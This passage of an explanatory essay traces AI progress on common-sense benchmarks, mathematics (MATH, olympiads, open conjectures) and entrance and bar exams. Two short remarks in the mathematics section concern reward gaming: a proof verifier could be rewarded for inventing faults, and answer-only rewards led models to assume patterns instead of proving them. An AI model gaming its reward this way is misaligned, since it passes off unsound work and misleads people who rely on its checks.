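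The method that succeeded began with *pretraining*, training a network on a large amount of ordinary text before giving it any particular task. BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, was pretrained to fill in hidden words. To answer a schema, a program hides the pronoun and checks whether BERT gives "the trophy" or "the suitcase" a higher probability in its place. This alone got 61.9% of the 273 standard questions right.

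In May 2019, Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019) raised this to 72.5% by fine-tuning, as they describe in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They used about 1,300 similar but easier problems that students had written, and 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia in which they had hidden a repeated noun. For each sentence, training reduced the quantity

L = −log P(right) + 20 × max(0, log P(wrong) − log P(right) + 0.2).

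The first term is small when the right candidate is probable. The second is zero once the right candidate is at least e^0.2 ≈ 1.22 times as probable as the wrong one. If "the trophy" is right and the network gives it a probability of 0.30 and "the suitcase" 0.35, the first term is 1.20 and the second is 20 × (0.15 + 0.2) ≈ 7.1, so L is about 8.3. If training shifts the probabilities to 0.40 and 0.30, the second term is 0 and L falls to 0.92. The loss therefore depends mostly on choosing correctly between the two candidates.

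Nearly all of the improvement came from the students' problems. Fine-tuning on them alone gave 71.4%, while fine-tuning on the Wikipedia sentences alone gave no improvement. The pairing of the problems also mattered. Fine-tuning on half of the problems gave 70.3% when they were kept as complete pairs, but 66.3% when one sentence was taken from every pair. So the network probably learned, among other things, to give weight to the swapped word. It can't have learned much about the world from 1,300 sentences, which cover very little of it. The network was still inconsistent. When the two parties were exchanged in schemas where that makes sense, it correctly changed its answer only 55% of the time.

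In November 2019, *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) reported 90.1% on the Winograd schemas using RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more training on more text. When researchers fine-tuned both networks on the students' problems, BERT scored 72.2% and RoBERTa 83.1%, so better pretraining accounted for about 11 points. Fine-tuning RoBERTa instead on more than 40,000 new problems added another seven. People had scored 92.1% in one study and 96.5% in another, so the result was within five points of human performance only by the first figure.

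The following year GPT-3 scored 88.3% without fine-tuning. OpenAI found that 132 of the schemas were in its training data in a different format, but GPT-3 did only slightly worse on the rest. Large collections of text first helped a great deal in 2019, seven years after the 2012 paper and three years after the contest.

### Hofstadter's warning

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted something like this in an email to Davis in February 2011. He expected the challenge to attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that would solve it without solving the problem of understanding. Two months later the researcher Ed Hovy told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student could probably work out how to do it, given the right resources, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he and his colleagues reached 72.5%.

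Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped create the test, co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* with Kocijan and conceded that Hofstadter had been right. The schemas were easy for people to solve and easy to mark, but they weren't an adequate test of common sense. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues think the mistake was to assume that a machine must use commonsense knowledge to work out what a pronoun refers to because people do. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) had already concluded that the successful systems had shown only an ability to resolve pronouns in short passages.

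Some of the evidence for this verdict comes from flaws in the schemas. In 37 of the 273 questions, a simple association, such as the one between roofs and repairs, reveals the answer. But a program that got those 37 right and guessed the other 236 would on average score only (37 + 118)/273, or about 57%, so these flaws don't explain a score of 90%. Yanai Elazar and colleagues argued in 2021 that lax marking, subtler flaws and leaks from the training data had all inflated the results. When they corrected for these, scores dropped considerably. Models of the time also often failed to pick the right explanation for a correct answer.

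A more serious objection is that a network fine-tuned on pronoun problems may be able to use what it knows only to resolve pronouns. A person who knows that a large object won't fit in a small container can also use that fact to pack a suitcase or follow a film.

This objection is weaker against GPT-3, which nobody had designed or fine-tuned to resolve pronouns. Hofstadter was right that somebody would solve the test long before machines had general common sense, but he was mostly wrong about how. He had expected engineers to find tricks for one narrow kind of sentence, but success came mainly from pretraining, which improved performance on almost every language task at once.

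It also suggests a reply to the organisers. No single test can establish common sense, but success on many different tests is cumulative evidence, because a trick for pronouns shouldn't help with other tasks. Sakaguchi and colleagues had some evidence of this kind. After fine-tuning on pronoun problems alone, RoBERTa scored 84.4% on COPA, a test of choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event, where guessing gives 50%. They thought this could be a sign of transferable knowledge, but warned that the tests might share the same flaws. In *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander argued more broadly that critics keep naming tasks that supposedly require true intelligence, and that a bigger model does them a few months or years later. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he also doubted that people themselves have the tidy model of the world that machines are said to lack.

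Success on several tests is stronger evidence of common sense when the tests are more independent. Ten multiple-choice tests written by similar people in similar ways may all contain the same unintended clues, so the strength of the evidence also depends on whether anyone has tried to remove them.

### WinoGrande and its filter

Sakaguchi and colleagues tried to do this with WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 problems. They paid online workers to write pairs of sentences, each containing a word from a randomly assigned how-to article so that the topics would vary. Three other workers checked every problem. About a third of the problems failed, mostly because they were ambiguous or could be answered from the words next to the blank alone.

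People can't see every such clue, so a program then searched for more. This *adversarial filtering* worked as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the problems, discard those, and use the network to turn each remaining problem into a list of numbers.
2. Train 64 very simple classifiers on these lists, each on a different random selection of 10,000 problems, and test each one on the problems left out of its selection.
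3. Give every problem a score, the share of these classifiers that got it right. If 48 out of 60 did, the score is 0.8.
4. Delete up to 500 of the problems with the highest scores, as long as these are at least 0.75. Repeat from step 2 until fewer than 500 qualify.

The classifiers are too simple to do any reasoning, so a problem that most of them solve probably contains a clue. In one such problem, William could only climb beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones "because he was very weak". A classifier can solve this by matching "weak" with the person described in negative terms. The filter left 12,282 problems.

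| Year | System | WinoGrande score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 79.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, not fine-tuned | 77.7% |
| 2021 | T5, fine-tuned on WinoGrande and other commonsense tests | 91.3% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 87.5% |
| 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 88.5% |
| | People, majority vote of three | 94.0% |

The filter kept models from reaching near-human scores for about two years. The remaining gap is hard to interpret because the human score comes from a vote of three people, which should be more accurate than one person's answer, and because some of the problems are flawed. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues found one about covering round tables with square tablecloths where the task is to say which of the two was square. They also found that 56% of the filtered problems had lost their partner. Without the partner, a clue elsewhere in the sentence could give away the answer, which swapping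 a word was meant to prevent.

The wording of the problems also affects how well models do. Every model tested did worse on the paraphrased WinoGrande problems in *WinoWhat* (2025) than on the originals. Most were small or medium-sized open models, so the result may not apply to the strongest systems.

### Grape juice and dining tables

Marcus and Davis avoided multiple choice altogether when they tested GPT-3 in August 2020. They wrote the beginning of a story and let GPT-3 continue it. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published some of the failures:

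- Someone with a cold absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."
- A dining table is wider than the doorway. GPT-3 proposed removing the door, cutting it in half with a table saw and taking away the top half.
- A lawyer's suit trousers are stained, but a clean and stylish bathing suit is available. GPT-3 sent the lawyer to court in the bathing suit.

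Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 "learns correlations between words, and nothing more". They thought more data would make such systems more fluent but not trustworthy. When they rewrote the grape juice story as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly answered that the drink was safe. They discounted this success because nobody can know in advance which wording will produce the right answer.

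At a different setting, GPT-3 sensibly suggested taking the table apart. The full list of results, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, has 157 tests, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Marcus and Davis called these totals "essentially meaningless" because they had chosen the stories to be difficult and had thrown out those that a game based on GPT-3 handled well. The examples prove that GPT-3 could fail badly at simple things, but they don't show how often it did.

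*Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) recounts how the economist Gary Smith repeated two of the stories in March 2022 and got much better answers from GPT-3. Smith suspected that OpenAI's contractors were writing them by hand, but he withdrew the claim after OpenAI denied it. More likely, the answers improved because OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-3 on human examples and ratings of good answers. One answer was also less sensible than Smith thought, since GPT-3 was asked how to get the table into the living room and proposed serving dinner in the dining room.

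That June, Alexander retried six of the published failures and judged four of the new answers good, one doubtful and one bad. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that someone who repeats only the failures can detect improvement but not decline. They reran 80 of the original stories and counted 40 successes, or 50%, compared with 45% two years earlier. In one story, six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-3 had correctly answered seven in 2020 but now answered five.

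They marked strictly, failing an otherwise good answer about eating soup in a restaurant because it suggested asking for a fork if there were no spoons. But they agreed that the mistakes had become subtler and the bizarre digressions rarer. A strictly marked pass rate can fail to show that kind of improvement.

GPT-4 did far better in 2023. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that it correctly answered all 15 problems in a set taken from Marcus's criticisms of GPT-2 and GPT-3. One reader suspected that the problems had been in its training data. Another replied that the articles about them contained only GPT-3's bad answers. That isn't quite right, since Marcus and Davis had explained that one should tip the table on its side or take off its legs. Better evidence comes from a reader who reworded a couple of the problems and found that GPT-4 did just as well. The check was small,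 but together with the 15 correct answers it suggests that GPT-3's mistakes were faults of one model, and those mistakes lasted less than three years.

Yann LeCun made a bolder claim in a podcast in January 2022. He said that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves with the table when you push it, because he believed that no text in the world explains this. Within about a year, users were getting the right answer from ChatGPT, and later from GPT-4. One question is weak evidence, especially once the podcast had made it famous. But LeCun, like Bar-Hillel, overlooked that a network can learn a fact from text that never states it, and many stories describe somebody bumping a table and spilling the drinks.

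### Trick questions

More recent tests of common sense often contain a trap. In one question from SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test from 2024, someone drops ice cubes into a pan where an egg is frying. The question gives some numbers and an average, and asks how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The arithmetic is a distraction, because the ice will have melted. Nine people averaged 84% on the test. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model at first, scored 42%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 76% in November 2025.

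Another question spread widely in February 2026: if someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? Many models answered "walk" because the distance is so short. The software company Opper tested 53 models ten times each, and only five answered "drive" every time. In a survey of 10,000 people, about 72% chose "drive". Developers have released much stronger models since then, so today's best systems probably do better on both tests.

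Models usually make these mistakes despite having the relevant knowledge. A model that recommends walking can usually explain, when asked directly, that a car has to be at the car wash to get clean. But the original question resembles a familiar one about short trips, and the model answers that one instead. Many models made the same kind of mistake in 2024 on a changed version of an old riddle. In the original riddle, a surgeon who is not the boy's father refuses to operate on "my son", and the solution is that the surgeon is his mother. The new version stated that the surgeon was the boy's father, but models still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

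Levesque and colleagues would not have separated misreading a question from lacking common sense, though misreading sounds like the smaller fault. They described thinking as "bringing this background knowledge to bear", and a model that has learned where cars get washed but still recommends walking has failed to do that. By the same standard, so did more than a quarter of the people in the survey. Marcus and Davis's complaint about the grape juice has lasted better than the rest of their criticism. A model may have the relevant knowledge, but a user still can't be sure that a particular wording will get the model to use it.

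## How did AI get from failing school mathematics to olympiad gold medals?

Answers to mathematics problems are easier to judge than whether GPT-3's stories showed common sense. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) collected 12,500 problems from American high school competitions. In one problem, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and must work out how many different pairs he can pick. The answer is seven: two yellows, or one of the six pairs of different colours. Versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 got between 3.0% and 6.9% of the answers right. Six university students tried 20 of the problems by hand in an hour. One who disliked mathematics got eight right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

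Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that, if trends continued, bigger versions of the same networks "will not solve our task in the foreseeable future". They expected progress to need new algorithms. In their tests, as GPT-2 grew from 0.1 to 1.5 billion weights, its score rose from 5.4% to 6.9%, or about 1.3 points for every tenfold increase in size. At that rate, reaching 40% would take about 26 more tenfold increases and a network with roughly 10³⁵ weights.

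In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who had helped create the benchmark, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score on it. They expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, and Steinhardt found the 2025 figure surprisingly high. At the end of June 2022, Google's Minerva scored 50.3%.

The warning about size was still right. Google had built Minerva from PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion weights. The 2021 trend predicts a score of about 10% for a network that size, and PaLM got 8.8%. Further training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages raised this to 33.6%. The rest of Minerva's improvement came from sampling many solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer, which helps because correct solutions reach the same answer while wrong ones tend to reach different answers. Minerva also wrote out its steps before answering. Hendrycks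 and colleagues had found in 2021 that this lowered the scores of small models, but about a year later it was useful on large ones. By September 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, got 94.8% on a sample of 500 of the problems.

### The olympiad and a bet

Scores on MATH depend only on the final answer, while the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, requires proofs. Contestants get three problems in each of two sessions of four and a half hours, and each problem is worth seven points, for a total of 42. In 2019 a group of researchers proposed the IMO Grand Challenge, which was to build an AI that wins a gold medal. They wanted an open-source program, released before the contest, that would write its proofs in a formal language a computer can check.

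Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about AI risk, disagreed about how soon an AI would win an olympiad gold. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance of a gold at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%. They bet credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit of credit if an AI won gold, and Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits if none did. The stakes differ because both thought a gold unlikely, so a win would be stronger evidence about who was right than the lack of one.

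Christiano thought the most likely route to gold was luck. He believed programs could already solve most olympiad geometry problems and many inequalities and functional equations, so one year's exam might happen to contain enough problems they could solve. He put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem on an exam below 4%.

### Searching for proofs that a computer can check

DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (January 2024) combined a language model with a program that derives everything it can from a diagram by fixed rules. Suppose a triangle has AB = AC and the program has to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. If it gets stuck, the language model suggests an addition to the diagram, such as the midpoint D of BC. The program can then show that triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so the angles at B and C are equal. AlphaGeometry had learned from 100 million synthetic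 examples which additions help. It solved 25 of 30 past olympiad geometry problems, while the average gold medallist would solve 25.9.

For other kinds of problem, DeepMind used Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Lean keeps track of what remains to be proved and accepts a step only if it follows, so a persuasive but wrong argument gets no credit. For example, to prove that the square of an even number n is even, the prover can write n as 2k for some whole number k, and must then show that (2k)² is twice a whole number. If the prover offers 2k² as that number, Lean confirms that (2k)² = 2 × 2k² and accepts the proof. If it offers k², Lean rejects the step because (2k)² doesn't equal 2k² in general.

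AlphaProof learned to write Lean proofs by trial and error:

1. A language model translated about a million ordinary problems into Lean, producing some 80 million formal statements. Many translations changed the problem, but a changed problem is still good practice.
2. A network looked at the current goal, proposed next steps, and estimated how promising each position was. A search program explored the best ones.
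3. Whenever Lean accepted a complete proof, that proof became training material, so the network could find harder proofs in the next round.
4. Faced with a very hard problem, the system generated many variations of it and trained on those before trying again.

In July 2024, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry solved four of that year's six olympiad problems after people had translated them into Lean. Two experienced olympiad mathematicians gave the proofs full marks, for a total of 28 points, one short of gold. Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. The solved problems included the hardest of the six, which only five contestants had solved. It was about a functional equation, one of the kinds of problem that Christiano had thought easier for machines. The result was silver-medal level only if the time limit is ignored, because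 AlphaProof took up to three days on some problems.

### Proofs in ordinary language

Language models that wrote proofs in plain English seemed much further behind. In March 2025, Ivo Petrov and colleagues tested several reasoning models on the six USA Mathematical Olympiad problems within hours of the problems' release, and had experts mark the proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* reported that every model in the first round scored below 5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out around the same time, later scored about 24%.

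The same models were good at contests that ask only for a number. Part of the problem was that their training had rewarded correct final answers. A model that worked out a few small cases, spotted a pattern and assumed that it always held could get as much reward as one that proved it. Petrov and colleagues saw models assume patterns in this way when writing proofs.

Four months later OpenAI announced a gold-level score at the 2025 IMO. According to the announcement by OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, an experimental language model sat two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. It solved five problems for 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. Three former medallists recruited by OpenAI marked its proofs. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score within the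 same time limit, and the olympiad's own graders marked its proofs.

Both failed on the sixth problem, which was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 by 2025 grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. The obvious arrangement leaves a diagonal uncovered and uses 4,048 tiles. The minimum is 2,112, which requires an arrangement that is hard to guess from smaller grids.

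Neither company published its full method, but in November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained a model that also solved five of the six problems. DeepSeek first trained a *verifier* to find gaps in an argument, using proofs that people had marked. Because a verifier can be rewarded for inventing faults, a second model checked whether the gaps were real. DeepSeek then trained the proof-writing model with the verifier's marks as its reward, so the reward no longer depended only on the final answer. The model also had to assess its own proofs honestly.

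How people used the models also mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 13 points on the 2025 olympiad paper, too few for a bronze medal. When Yichen Huang and Lin Yang had the same model repeatedly criticise and repair its drafts, it solved five problems. So the model already had some of the ability in the spring, but a single attempt at each proof didn't reveal it.

Christiano's bet is a little awkward to settle. The 2025 systems were secret and wrote their proofs in English, which the Grand Challenge didn't allow, though the startup Harmonic announced Lean proofs of the same five problems later that month. Yudkowsky's own wording required only that the technical capability exist by the end of 2025, and it did. A lucky selection of exam problems doesn't explain the result, because general language models solved all but the hardest one.

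Early in 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt said in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that basically every leading model could get gold on the most recent olympiad. That July a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote achieved the first perfect score by an AI (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Huawei also announced a perfect score. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and RedNote sent its model's solutions to the organisers for marking. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks.

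### From set problems to open ones

Olympiad problems have solutions already known to whoever set them, so sceptics could accept the medals and still doubt that AI would discover anything. In March 2025 Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued that models on their current course would be obedient students, good at answering questions but unable to ask the ones that lead to breakthroughs.

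In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. By August the doubt had narrowed. Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, sorted the AI results so far into counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove and new applications of known techniques. This description was reasonable at the time, since two of July's best-known results, on the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans and Maxwell conjectures, were also disproofs.

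On 1 August OpenAI published ten results from an early version of its model Astra. According to Willison's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), nobody had made progress on the main question of any of these problems for at least ten years. OpenAI's statement, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*, says that each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on" its problem, though people often say that Astra solved all ten. The statement puts the total cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison noticed that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had tried. The newsletter Understanding AI guessed that Astra had succeeded on at most 1 to 5% of the problems it tried, and pointed to a benchmark of 50 open problems on which AI had solved three.

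In October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. The model completely solved about 234 of the 372 (63%), or roughly 6% of all the problems it tried. A typical result took a few hours of computing. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples.

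One of the October proofs settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. It concerns systems of equations such as x − y = 3, each linking two unknowns, in clock arithmetic with a fixed number of hours. The conjecture says that, with enough hours on the clock, it is NP-hard (as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method) to distinguish a system where nearly all the equations can hold together from one where hardly any can. The conjecture has many consequences. One concerns splitting a network into two groups with as many links between them as possible. A fast method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

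This proof doesn't fit easily into Schneier's two categories. In Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, says that the proof uses a completely new construction. Other results do reuse old ideas. Roman Sauer wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that two of the solutions relied on a favourite trick of his, for problems that "could not be farther apart". He still called them deeply creative, and added that mathematicians are often said to have only a few tricks each, which they keep reusing. If reusing tricks counts as making new mathematics when people do it, it's hard to see why it shouldn't when AI does it.

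### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result, which came in two stages, concerns the Riemann zeta function, a formula whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip of the plane between 0 and 1, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that they are all on the centre line, at ½. Before October 2026, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from slivers along the strip's edges that narrow with height. OpenAI's model proved that none of these zeros lie to the right of 7/8 or, by symmetry, to the left of 1/8.

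The bound limits how far the count of primes below x can differ from its predicted value. The error is at most roughly x^(7/8) if zeros could lie as far out as 7/8, and roughly x^(1/2) if they are all on the centre line. For x = 10¹⁶, these limits are about 10¹⁴ and 10⁸, so the full Riemann hypothesis gives a bound about a million times tighter. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called the first stage a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH".

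Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the full proof, which he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes it as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people have ever written. By the next day, independent mathematicians had run it through several proof checkers, which accepted every step. People can trust the result without reading all those lines, as long as they confirm that the short statement at the end is the Riemann hypothesis.

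Alpöge and Claude worked together on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began in a simpler mathematical setting, then steered the search towards another where he might be able to combine two ideas. He says that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* counts a problem as "solved by AI" only if the core ideas unambiguously came from the AI, so this proof might not qualify. The October results are better evidence of what models can do with little help.

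No one yet understands why the hypothesis is true. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that Alpöge tried to produce a version of the proof for human readers but gave up after more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians usually want a proof to explain why a result is true, and by that standard the work isn't finished.

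### How much of the doubt is left

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* had estimated that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, half a year should settle

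100 × (1 − 2^(−0.5/100)) ≈ 0.35

problems out of 100, so the recent pace is about 90 times faster. The lists differ and AI Impacts warns of biases in its own, but no plausible bias is that large. djbinder also checked the idea that AI mainly finds counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, these made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

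These results therefore disproved the claim that AI can't produce new mathematics, little more than a year after Wolf's essay. But Wolf's main point was about asking questions, and people had posed all of these problems. After the unit distance result, Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told The Washington Post that the models still lacked an understanding of "why it is that we're doing what we're doing". He said they solve a problem but have no broader agenda that it belongs to. Nobody has proposed a test for this as clear as an olympiad paper.

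Some of the hardest set problems also remain unsolved. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. Grigori Perelman had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, by 2003. AI has since helped to settle two more, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster strengthened the result in November. In late November, Yam News listed four as still open: P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and the "mass gap" half of the Yang–Mills problem from particle physics. OpenAI has published partial results on the Hodge and Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjectures.

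## What did passing bar and medical exams show?

The olympiad tests a single subject. In 2011, Japan's National Institute of Informatics chose a much broader exam when it started the Todai Robot project, which aimed to build a program that could get into the University of Tokyo. NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013) gives the project's targets as a high score by 2016 on the National Center Test, the first stage of admission to many Japanese universities, and a pass in 2021 on Tokyo's own exam.

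In 2016 the program scored 525 out of 950 on a mock version of the first-stage test, 14 points more than the year before. DOGObooks' *Japanese AI Robot To Get A "Real" Job* (2016) reports that Tokyo required at least 80%, or 760 points. But the program's standard score was 57.1, on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so it beat roughly three-quarters of the candidates.

The team gave up on the University of Tokyo that November. Its leader, Noriko Arai, said that AI was bad at questions whose answer "requires the ability to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum", according to The Japan Times (2016). She was explaining the failure of one program, but she applied the explanation to AI in general. Arai also worried about the students the program had beaten. In Business Insider's *A robot did better than 80% of students*, she describes children who study much as the program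 did, without absorbing the meaning.

LifePrompt, an AI company in Tokyo, has given ChatGPT the entrance exams since 2024. On the national test that replaced the National Center Test, ChatGPT scored 66% in 2024, 91% in 2025 and 97% in 2026, according to bne IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan's university entrance exams*. In 2024, ChatGPT failed the University of Tokyo's own exam, which requires long written answers. In 2026, teachers from a large cram school marked the answers of ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking. It scored 503 out of 550 in the science track, where the best admitted student got 453, and 452 in humanities, where the best got 434, according to Japan Forward's *Weekly News Digest* (2026).

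So a general language model completed the task within ten years of Arai's statement, about four years after the project's own deadline. The 2026 questions were new, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the result. ChatGPT's weakest subject on that year's national test was Japanese, but it still scored 90% (Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects*). It can evidently answer most of the questions that Arai thought required a grasp of meaning. But if Arai is right that students can do well without grasping meaning, a high score can't prove that ChatGPT grasps it.

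### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Many US states license lawyers through the Uniform Bar Exam, which takes 12 hours over two days. Its 200 multiple-choice questions are worth half of the 400 points. Six essays are worth another 120, and two practical exercises, such as writing a memo from a supplied file of documents, are worth the last 80. The pass mark is between 260 and 273, depending on the state.

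In December 2022, Bommarito and Katz tested GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022). With the best prompt, it got 50.3% right, where guessing would get 25%. They predicted that a language model would pass this part within 18 months, and one did in about three. In March 2023, OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that GPT-4 had scored 298 on the whole exam, around the 90th percentile, compared with 213 and the 10th percentile for GPT-3.5.

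Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, describe how they ran the test and arrive at almost the same totals.

| Part of the exam | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (200 points) | 116 | 157 |
| Essays (120 points) | 60 | 84 |
| Practical exercises (80 points) | 37 | 56 |
| Total (400 points) | 213 | 297 |

GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the bar exam's multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 68% for the average student. OpenAI checked the questions against GPT-4's training data and found none of them there.

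### Better than 90% of whom?

The bar examiners don't publish percentiles for this exam. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that the 90% figure matches a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois. Most people take the bar exam in July, and those who fail can try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. Repeaters do much worse than first-time candidates, so a given score beats a larger share of candidates in February than in July.

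Martínez kept GPT-4's scores as they were and changed only the people it was compared with.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last step is easy to reproduce. Out of 100 people taking the exam for the first time, about 62 score below GPT-4. About 31 of those score below 270, the most common pass mark, so they don't become lawyers. Without them, GPT-4 beats 31 of the remaining 69 people, and

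31 / 69 ≈ 0.45.

(The abstract gives the 48th percentile, which is the paper's figure for a score of 300.)

The 15th percentile for GPT-4's writing is probably too low. Martínez got this figure by removing everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, as if they had all failed the exam. But some of them would have passed by making up the points on multiple choice, and GPT-4 outscored them on writing.

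According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion. The February chart exists, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 was better than 90% of lawyers, as it is popularly read. Martínez estimated that GPT-4 was close to an average new lawyer. GPT-4 passed regardless of its percentile, since its score of 297 is enough in every state that uses the exam.

### Who marked the essays?

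The written score is less certain than the multiple-choice score, which Martínez replicated. Two members of Katz's team, a law professor and a practising lawyer, marked the written answers by comparing them with good answers from real candidates. They had no official marking guide and no training as bar examiners, and at first they knew which answers came from GPT-4. They tried to mark conservatively, and colleagues who marked a blinded sample were at least as generous. The team also gave GPT-4 each part of a question separately because this produced more detailed answers.

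GPT-4's average written mark was 4.2 out of 6, which converts to 4.2/6 × 200 = 140 points. With 157 points from multiple choice, it needed another 113 to reach 270, or an average mark of

113 / 200 × 6 ≈ 3.4.

GPT-4 deserved to fail only if the markers gave every answer 0.8 marks too many. That seems unlikely, but a much smaller error would change its rank. Martínez calculates that if the written score were nine points lower, GPT-4 would drop from the 42nd to the 24th percentile for writing among first-time test-takers. By the paper's table, its overall rank would drop from the 62nd percentile to about the 52nd.

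GPT-4's score also depended on the prompt. When Martínez told it only to answer the question, it got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right. With a fuller prompt that included worked examples, it got 79.5%. Among first-time candidates, those scores are at the 64th and 87th percentiles.

### Law exams since GPT-4

Models have since almost reached the maximum score on multiple-choice law tests. GPT-4 scored 163 out of 180 on the American law school admission test. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), five of six leading models answered more than 97% of over 1,000 such questions correctly. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scores on all four Indian multiple-choice exams.

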